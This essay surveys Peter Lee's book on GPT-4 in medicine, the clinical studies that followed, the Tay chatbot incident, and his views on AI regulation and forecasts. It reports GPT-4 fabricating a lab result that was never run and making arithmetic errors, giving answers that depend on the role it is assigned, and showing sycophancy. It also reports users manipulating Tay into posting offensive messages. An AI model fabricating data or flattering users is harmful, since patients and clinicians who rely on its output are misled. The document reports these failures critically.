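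Two other errors appear in Lee's second chapter without comment. GPT-4 explained an insurance statement by saying that the plan allowed $116.62 and paid $102.23, leaving the patient to pay $24.39, but the difference is $14.39. Lee also asked for the runner's newly ordered blood tests in a format that hospital record systems can read. The output included a final result of 7.2 millimoles per litre for an electrolyte test that nobody had yet run. These examples support Lee's warning about checking GPT-4's output, but they also show how easily a careful reader who knows about the problem can miss such errors.

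The checker's answer can also depend on its instructions. Kohane and his colleagues later gave GPT-4 the case of a short boy with low but measurable growth hormone. It recommended treatment when told to act as a paediatric endocrinologist. In a separate session, as an insurer's employee, it recommended against treatment and gave what Kohane thought were better scientific reasons.

### The journal article and the reviews

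*Benefits, Limits, and Risks of GPT-4 as an AI Chatbot for Medicine* (Lee, Bubeck and Petro, 2023), a companion article for doctors, appeared in the New England Journal of Medicine on 30 March 2023. Joseph Petro worked at Nuance, a Microsoft subsidiary that sells software for writing medical notes. Kohane was a guest editor of the journal's series on AI.

The article's examples included writing up a visit, answering exam questions and giving a doctor a "curbside consult", the informal advice that colleagues give each other. Lee, Bubeck and Petro warned that false answers could be subtle and convincing enough for the person asking to believe them. They recommended verifying answers and, like the book, suggested using a new GPT-4 session as one way to check them. GeekWire reported that an accompanying editorial raised the concern that people without medical training would be easier to fool.

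Millenson (2023) objected in Forbes that the article called GPT-4's responses generally useful "without giving detailed specifics". He contrasted it with a test by Stanford researchers, who gave the model 64 clinical scenarios and were less willing to recommend it for such consultations.

The doubt about the Sparks paper's isolated successes applies to the book as well, because the authors chose which conversations to print. Lee did take some care over fairness. The dialogues mostly show GPT-4's first response to each prompt, because regenerating answers until a good one appears would be like giving a job candidate several attempts at a question. The book reports one overall score, for the licensing exam, with little detail about the test.

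Reviewers mostly liked the book. HBI's *The massive potential generative AI offers for health care* described GPT-4's contributions as astonishing, though it called a Microsoft executive and a Harvard informatics professor "not perhaps entirely unbiased". In *Book Review*, Smith (2023), who runs a health technology company, praised the variety that a computer scientist, a doctor and a journalist brought to the subject, but wanted more radical forecasts. Dave deBronkart, a patient advocate who blogs as e-Patient Dave, was the most enthusiastic. He called the book "super precise in its foresight" in *The AI Revolution, Revisited* (e-Patient Dave, 2025), shortly before appearing as a guest on Lee's podcast.

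### Less paperwork

Lee thought most about paperwork, which by the book's estimate took up about half the working day of many doctors and nurses. He disclosed that reducing it was also a business opportunity for Microsoft, which had acquired Nuance. Nuance makes DAX, an ambient documentation product that listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note.

This prediction did best. Kohane said in 2025 that he had never seen a technology adopted faster in medicine, even though insurers did not pay hospitals extra for using it. Lee had argued inside Microsoft against making such a product, partly because he believed health systems would not pay for it, and admitted he had been "proven wrong".

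Wide adoption does not show that the software saves time. Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors in 14 specialties at UCLA Health to use DAX, use a rival called Nabla, or carry on as usual for two months. Compared with the doctors who carried on as usual:

| Product | Share of visits in which doctors used it | Change in time spent writing notes |
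|---|---|---|
| DAX | 33.5% | −1.7%, not statistically significant |
| Nabla | 29.5% | −9.5% |

Doctors in both groups reported less exhaustion and a lighter workload. They also reported occasional significant inaccuracies. The doctors used the software in only about a third of visits and had only two months to change their habits, so the averages may understate what a regular user would gain.

Kohane suspected that doctors in such trials review the drafts unusually carefully because they know they are being watched. If so, they will save more time in ordinary use but catch fewer mistakes. Goldberg put more weight on the doctors who told her they no longer finished their notes at home in the evening. A study of AI-drafted replies to patients' emails had a similar result to the UCLA trial. The replies were longer and friendlier, but doctors saved no clear amount of time. e-Patient Dave reported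 that the doctors found the work less mentally tiring.

### Better diagnosis

Lee and his coauthors also predicted that AI would check doctors' work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied something close to Lee's AI verifier in real clinics. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, used an OpenAI model to build a tool that reviewed clinicians' decisions during visits and alerted them to possible errors. Across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, the researchers compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who did not. Independent doctors then reviewed a sample of the records.

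Clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. This is much better evidence than a set of conversations, but the reviewers judged records, and the study found no significant difference in how many patients said they felt better. OpenAI was also a partner in the study.

Microsoft's own diagnostic system produced more dramatic results. Lee credited it to the Microsoft AI team under Mustafa Suleyman, so it did not come from Lee's laboratories. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into step-by-step exercises. The system started with a short description of the patient and had to ask questions and order tests, each at a price, before settling on a diagnosis. Another language model had the full case and provided findings on request.

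The system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the favoured diagnosis, one watches the cost and one checks the work for consistency. With OpenAI's o3, it diagnosed about 80 percent of the cases correctly. Twenty-one practising doctors from the United States and Britain averaged 20 percent on 56 of the cases and spent more on tests.

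The comparison disadvantaged the doctors. They were generalists facing cases that would normally go to specialists, and the researchers did not let them use search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI. Every patient in the set had a serious illness that was hard to diagnose, so the study could not measure how often the system would raise a false alarm about a healthy person. Lee qualified the results in the podcast's final episode, saying they held for "very, very hard, rare cases". Much of the accuracy came from OpenAI's o3 model. On its own, o3 did almost as well as MAI-DxO, though its tests cost more than three times as much.

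Doctors who use an accurate model do not necessarily become as accurate as the model. In the podcast, Bubeck cited a study in which doctors alone scored about 75 percent, ChatGPT alone 90 percent, and doctors with ChatGPT 80 percent. This was probably the trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, in which 50 doctors worked on written cases. The benefit was even smaller than Bubeck remembered, as doctors who had GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those who did not scored 74 percent. Kohane thought that typing in the right context took too much effort, and that AI would help more if it listened throughout a visit. The Nairobi tool was somewhat similar, in that clinicians did not have to decide when to consult it.

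### Help for patients

Goldberg was the most disappointed of the three. In 2025 she called the lack of good products for patients "by far the most frustrating thing". She had hoped that people could load their complete medical records into an AI system and question it as they would a specialist. The book had also predicted large benefits for the half of humanity without decent health care, but she still saw little use of AI among them. The Nairobi study is an exception, though its tool advised clinicians rather than patients.

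Kohane disagreed in part. He said people with a real health problem were now routinely using AI, often because they faced a wait of months for a family doctor. He also described entering a former student's cancer diagnosis and mutations into GPT-4 and asking about treatment. The response cast doubt on the diagnosis, which turned out to be wrong. The case is striking, but it depended on a Harvard professor who knew what to enter and whom to tell.

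Ordinary users did much worse in a randomised study. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used one of three language models, and the others used whatever they normally would. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 percent, which was no better than the comparison group. The models dated from 2024 and the participants were not really ill, so newer systems and more motivated patients might do better, but the result supports Goldberg's early worry about leaving patients alone with the technology.

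### What the authors said they had missed

The authors reunited for two episodes in 2025 and were fairly open about the book's gaps. Lee had written about a model that argued with its users, but had not foreseen the opposite fault, sycophancy, a tendency to flatter and agree with them. He also had not thought of retrieval-augmented generation, which finds relevant documents, such as parts of a patient's chart, and gives them to the model along with the question. He first expected this method to solve hallucination, but found the problem harder than that. By 2025, Lee said, basic models made up far less than before, but the newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, made up more than the basic ones.

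Goldberg said she and her coauthors had "totally missed" models that could interpret images and "totally punted" on regulation. Lee thought they had underplayed bias, such as earlier image-reading systems working less well on dark skin. Kohane resisted this criticism, arguing that researchers can measure and partly correct a model's bias but can hardly do either for 100,000 doctors.

In the final episode from Microsoft Research, Lee said a more basic fault was that he and his co-authors had been "fixated" on individual doctors, nurses and patients and had neglected the teams and institutions around them. He had seen the same problem at Microsoft, where individual programmers became 20 to 30 percent more productive with AI but a team of 25 did not gain as much. In a hospital, one person's gain can be lost at even more points. Kohane gave the example of a patient who receives an excellent heart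 transplant but might still have a stroke because nobody prescribed blood thinners afterwards. Kohane said he would be surprised if AI had yet produced any measurable improvement in quality across a whole health system.

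## Lee's stated views on AI's benefits, risks and regulation

Lee had to apologise for Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft had tested but still misjudged. Microsoft put Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24 and to learn how people talk. Tay was soon posting racist, sexist and anti-Semitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline in less than 24 hours.

### Tay and testing in public

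Lee apologized for the chatbot Tay in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). Microsoft already ran XiaoIce, a chatbot used by some 40 million people in China, and wanted to know whether something similar would appeal in a very different culture. Lee wrote that the developers had put in "a lot of filtering", run user studies and stress-tested Tay, but had made "a critical oversight" that a coordinated group of users exploited. Microsoft took full responsibility for not foreseeing this. Lee argued that nobody can predict every way people will misuse an AI system, so developers have to improve it step by step with many people, often in public, and with great caution.

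Other accounts fit poorly with parts of this explanation. Fortune (2016) reported that Microsoft had designed Tay to repeat users' statements and apparently had no automatic filter for racist labels. Tay sent a reporter for MIT Technology Review a tweet about rape after the reporter did little more than doubt that it could summarise a Wikipedia entry. Microsoft may have had other filters, and the attackers may already have influenced Tay by then. Still, a list of forbidden words is one of the simplest precautions, and Lee never said what the oversight was.

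In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) argued that Microsoft should have expected this kind of trouble, even if it could not foresee the exact form. Developers of ordinary software finalize the code before release, so they can usually trace an error to its cause. Software that learns from its users keeps changing, and its developers can't be sure how it will behave. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky held that this uncertainty makes developers more responsible for watching the system, rather than excusing them. They also pointed to Candid, a social network whose software learned about conversation by scoring people's posts and never wrote anything itself.

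Miller and colleagues thought that human monitoring would have kept all the offensive tweets from the public, but that would have required somebody to approve each tweet before it appeared. The comparison with Candid weakens Lee's defence more, because it suggests that Microsoft could have learned something similar from a system less able to offend.

Kevin Scott said on a podcast quoted by Fortune (2023) that Tay had taught Microsoft to get serious about safety and ethics. The company prepared more carefully before putting GPT-4 into Bing, but it did much of that work in secret, although Lee had recommended public testing.

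### The forecast of human-level AI

In the March 2023 Microsoft Research podcast, Lee described choosing research topics by looking for "inevitable futures", things that will definitely be true eventually, and working backwards from them. As an earlier example, Lee had predicted that cancer would be largely solved in ten years, while ageing populations would suffer more neurological disease. Lee concluded that medical research, which put most of its money into cancer, was preparing for the wrong future. In the podcast, Lee added that general AI at or beyond human intelligence looked increasingly inevitable, "maybe much less than five years" away.

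So far the forecast has held up well. By December 2026, AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics and could often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though they still confidently gave false answers. Lee did not say what would count as human-level intelligence, so nobody can judge the forecast simply right or wrong, and the five years do not end until March 2028. He made a prediction that is easier to check in his 2024 interview in The Korea Daily. He said that complex mathematics, planning and learning through interaction were still difficult for AI, but that future systems would manage them. AI systems managed complex mathematics about two years later.

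Lee's use of the word "inevitable" is harder to defend. In 2025, responding to a prediction by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Kohane said that eliminating cancer would be "super hard" because researchers barely understand all the ways the disease evolves around treatments. His objection also applies to Lee's example. Planning research around an inevitable future makes sense only if the planner can tell inevitable futures from likely ones.

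### Treating machines as people

Lee thinks people cannot help feeling that a language model is a person, even when they know it has no feelings. In the March 2023 podcast, Lee attributed this to "hardwiring" in the brain and compared it to an optical illusion, which persists even after someone explains it. Lee offered the comparison as an intuition and cited no experiments, but it fits Lee's own experience of taking the early GPT-4's objections to impersonating Kohane as a scolding.

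If Lee is right, telling users that a chatbot is only software will do little to change how they feel about it, and its maker's design choices will matter more. Miller and colleagues had criticised Microsoft for one such choice. Tay's Twitter account identified it as a bot, but a picture of a young woman accompanied every tweet, which they regarded as an implicit deception.

In a 2025 Microsoft Research podcast with the book's coauthors, Lee predicted that machines would increasingly replace doctors' skills, to the point that patients would object to a doctor who tried to work without a computer. But sick people also want the comfort of an authority figure, and Lee did not know whether they would ever accept a machine as one.

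### The "brain in a box" argument

Lee's most detailed argument about regulation also compares a model to a person. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats some programs as medical devices in their own right, a category called software as a medical device. In the March 2023 podcast, Lee argued that GPT-4 did not fit it:

1. The FDA's methods suit software with a narrow task and a single right answer. Microsoft and Adaptive Biotechnologies, for example, had built a system that identifies patterns in a patient's T-cell receptors, the molecules that certain immune cells use to recognise their targets. To get FDA approval, they could freeze the model's weights, meaning its parameters.
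2. GPT-4 has no single task. Its responses vary, and some of the questions people ask it have no known answer.
3. Validating it is therefore like validating a doctor's brain in a box. Lee named a colleague, the spine surgeon Jim Weinstein, and asked how anyone would go about testing his brain if it arrived that way.
4. Since nobody knows how, the rules should for now bind the people who use the model, from doctors and nurses to receptionists and insurance adjusters. The medical community should write these rules and, if necessary, enforce them through licensing and certification.
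5. Universities should meanwhile study how to validate such a system. If they succeed, the FDA could create a new kind of medical device and relieve people of some of the burden.

Lee admitted to being deliberately "overdramatic" and expected many listeners to object to the comparison with a human brain.

Lee's argument is convincing about generality, where it matches the point about clinical trials that Kohane makes in the book. It is less convincing about whether the software stays fixed. Lee said part of the system was "in constant evolution", but conceded moments later that it was not actively learning. A company can freeze one version of a language model, as it can any other program, and testers can handle varying answers by asking the same question many times.

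Lee also assumed too quickly that what holds for the whole model holds for every use of it. A regulator that cannot approve GPT-4 for all of medicine might still approve a product that uses it for one purpose, such as checking drug doses, based on evidence for that purpose. The trial in Nairobi clinics tested a tool built on a general model in much this way.

Another possibility is to license an AI system as if it were a doctor. Bakul Patel and David Blumenthal raised this idea in an article that Lee discussed with the coauthors in 2025. A model might have to complete a certain amount of training, pass tests and report its performance. Lee had rejected the idea while writing the book and remained sceptical. He said doctors are licensed on the assumption that they have many qualities no exam tests, such as common sense and caring about human life.

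Kohane asked what Lee was comparing AI with. Doctors who often perform a risky procedure get better results than those who rarely do, yet no rule requires them to perform a minimum number or to tell the patient how many they have done. He suggested supervising an AI system until it had done a task perhaps a thousand times and then letting it work alone, though he saw no practical place to test it.

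Lee's two positions are that AI is too much like a doctor to test as a device and not enough like one to license. Each is reasonable, but together they leave AI without a category and put the duties on hospitals and doctors, who are the customers of companies like Microsoft.

### Who would write and enforce the rules

Lee's stated reason for caution was access to AI's benefits. According to the book's chapter on safety, safeguards must not put those benefits out of reach of many people who need them. But Microsoft, Lee's employer, also had a business interest. In the March 2023 podcast, Lee described administrative software for health care as "bread and butter for Microsoft's businesses". In *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*, Lima-Strong (2025) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined Altman and two other executives in urging senators to take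 a hands-off approach to AI.

Lee's argument could be right even though it suits Microsoft, and he left open the possibility of FDA approval later. It is unclear whether he ever made this case to Congress. An MIT Technology Review biography lists testimony to the House Science and Technology Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee but gives no dates or subjects.

Rules that apply only to users would leave some problems unaddressed. Michelle Mello and Neel Guha, interviewed by Stanford Law School (2024), said liability for AI-assisted care is complex and involves hospitals and developers as well as practitioners. Users also cannot see every fault. Kohane imagined a system that set a drug's dose 20 percent too high, raising the complication rate from 1 percent to 5 percent. An individual doctor might never notice, because most patients would still be fine. He also expected hospitals short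 of money to adjust AI systems to upcode, or bill for more than the care justifies.

In response, Kohane proposed MedLog, a record of every medical decision that involves AI. It would store the exact version of the model, the data it received and the context of the decision. Investigators could use it like an aircraft's flight recorder after a patient died, and hospitals could check it for strange patterns before any deaths occurred. MedLog would allow some oversight of the software without first solving the problem of the brain in the box, though it would not prove that a model was safe.

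The health professions have begun writing the guidelines Lee wanted. Lee, Ravitsky and colleagues discussed a code of conduct that Laura Adams was leading at the National Academy of Medicine in *Laws, norms, and ethics for AI in health*. Adams and her colleagues reviewed at least 60 existing sets of principles and published a draft in 2024 with six commitments, including one to share AI's risks and benefits fairly. Adams called the code a "touchstone" and hoped organisations would use it to think about their own codes. Lee had proposed stricter guidelines that would put medical licences at stake.

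Kohane thought the lack of federal rules gave health care leaders a unique opportunity to say what regulation they needed, but in 2025 he had seen no evidence that they were taking it. Doctors were already consulting AI on their own phones while their hospitals were reviewing official uses, so even good guidelines for users would be hard to enforce.

Goldberg wanted regulation to come sooner. She said that the biotechnology industry in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had grown because the city set clear rules on matters such as laboratory waste. Her claim that the United States had no standing regulation of AI in medicine was too sweeping, since the FDA had been approving devices that use machine learning for years, but it was a fair complaint about general models. Kohane agreed that rules could reduce uncertainty about liability, but feared regulation that "locks down the present".

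Lee had proposed rules for users as a temporary arrangement that research might later replace, so the plan also depended on researchers finding better tests. Two years later, in 2025, Lee said that evaluation "hasn't gotten that much deeper" since the time of the book, when the best measure available was a score on the medical licensing exam.

### Jobs, unequal access and "responsible AI"

Lee's concerns extended beyond medicine. In March 2023, Lee named errors and misinformation, but considered two other issues bigger: job losses, perhaps on the scale of whole societies, and new divides between people with and without access to AI. Lee therefore doubted that "responsible AI", Microsoft's name for its work on harms, fairness and safety, was still the right term, and in *Research in the Era of AI* preferred "AI and society".

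The change makes sense, because if an accurate translation program puts a thousand translators out of work, safety engineers have no error to fix. But the older name at least implies that somebody is responsible. Lee described Microsoft's research on such effects and the hundreds of people in its responsible AI organisation, but he didn't propose a specific remedy for lost jobs or unequal access in either talk.

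In the keynote, Lee also spoke of risks "that we don't even understand or realize yet today". Lee did not mention a loss of human control over AI or a slowdown in its development in either the keynote or the podcast. The podcast was largely about medicine and the keynote about research plans, so these omissions are not evidence of Lee's opinion on loss of control or a slowdown.

### Open and closed models

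In a 2024 interview, Lee favoured a mix of closed AI models and open ones, which anyone can use and modify. He acknowledged the risks of open models but said that open publication lets more people use AI. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network researcher whose early work Lee had doubted, had compared open-source AI to "open-source nuclear weapons". When the interviewer objected that Microsoft's small Phi-3 model was not really open source, Lee replied that the company had disclosed the model's weights and the technical principles behind it.

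This does not answer Hinton. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public, so the danger depends on what the model can do. Phi-3 was small enough to run on a phone, so releasing it safely would not show that a company could safely release its most powerful system. The mix Lee favoured also resembled Microsoft's catalogue, in which cloud customers could choose between OpenAI's models and alternatives such as Phi-3.

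### Expected benefits and the remaining obstacles

Lee told the JoongAng Ilbo that health care and education were the two most exciting fields for AI, and gave many more examples from health care and science. One was GigaPath, a model Microsoft developed with the Providence health network to help diagnose cancer from digital images of tissue. Herrera described another project, InnerEye, which aimed to automate the slow work of outlining tumours and healthy tissue before radiation treatment.

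In a smaller example from his former field, Lee was "surprised and tickled" to see Microsoft's program analysis group using GPT-4 to help write loop invariants, statements that he and Necula had to write by hand for proof-carrying code.

When GeekWire asked in 2024 about the main technical hurdles, Lee named three:

- Scientific models need to work together with language models. Transformers, the type of neural network behind GPT-4, can learn patterns in proteins, materials and air currents as well as in human language. Lee wanted to know whether combining these abilities would strengthen each of them.
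- AI agents need to plan an action, carry it out and respond to the result. They also need to work in teams of people and other agents with well-defined roles.
- Data centres are hard to manage at the size AI requires. Even replacing old hardware or routing the cables had become a difficult research problem.

The first of these is most relevant to the "AI-enabled virtual patients, populations and labs" that, according to GeekWire, Lee meant to work on at Microsoft Science. Hoifung Poon, who leads Microsoft's research on evidence from patient records, had described a similar goal in *Towards Virtual Patient*. Poon proposed training AI on health records, medical images and molecular data to build a digital twin, a model that forecasts how a patient's disease will progress and respond to treatment. Researchers could then run virtual clinical trials by comparing the forecasts for many simulated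 patients under different treatments.

The main difficulty is distinguishing correlation from cause, a problem Lee had raised in 2023. For example, a drug might reduce deaths from 50 to 40 percent among severely ill patients and from 20 to 10 percent among mildly ill ones. If doctors give it to 90 of 100 severe patients but only 10 of 100 mild ones, 37 of the 100 patients who take it die (36 severe and 1 mild), compared with 23 of the 100 who do not (5 severe and 18 mild). A model trained only on the totals would predict that the drug increases deaths, even though it helps both groups.

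Researchers can compare similarly ill patients if the records show how ill each one was. Records often omit this, because a doctor may have judged it from the patient's appearance without writing it down. More data does not fix this, since hundreds of millions of records can all omit the same information. Virtual trials might therefore be most useful for choosing which treatments to test, with ordinary randomised trials still needed to confirm the results.

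Microsoft's interests were shifting by the time Lee announced their departure. Herrera reported in October 2026 that the company had worked with Harvard Medical School and the Mayo Clinic to improve its Copilot assistant, but had more recently focused it on business rather than general or medical use.
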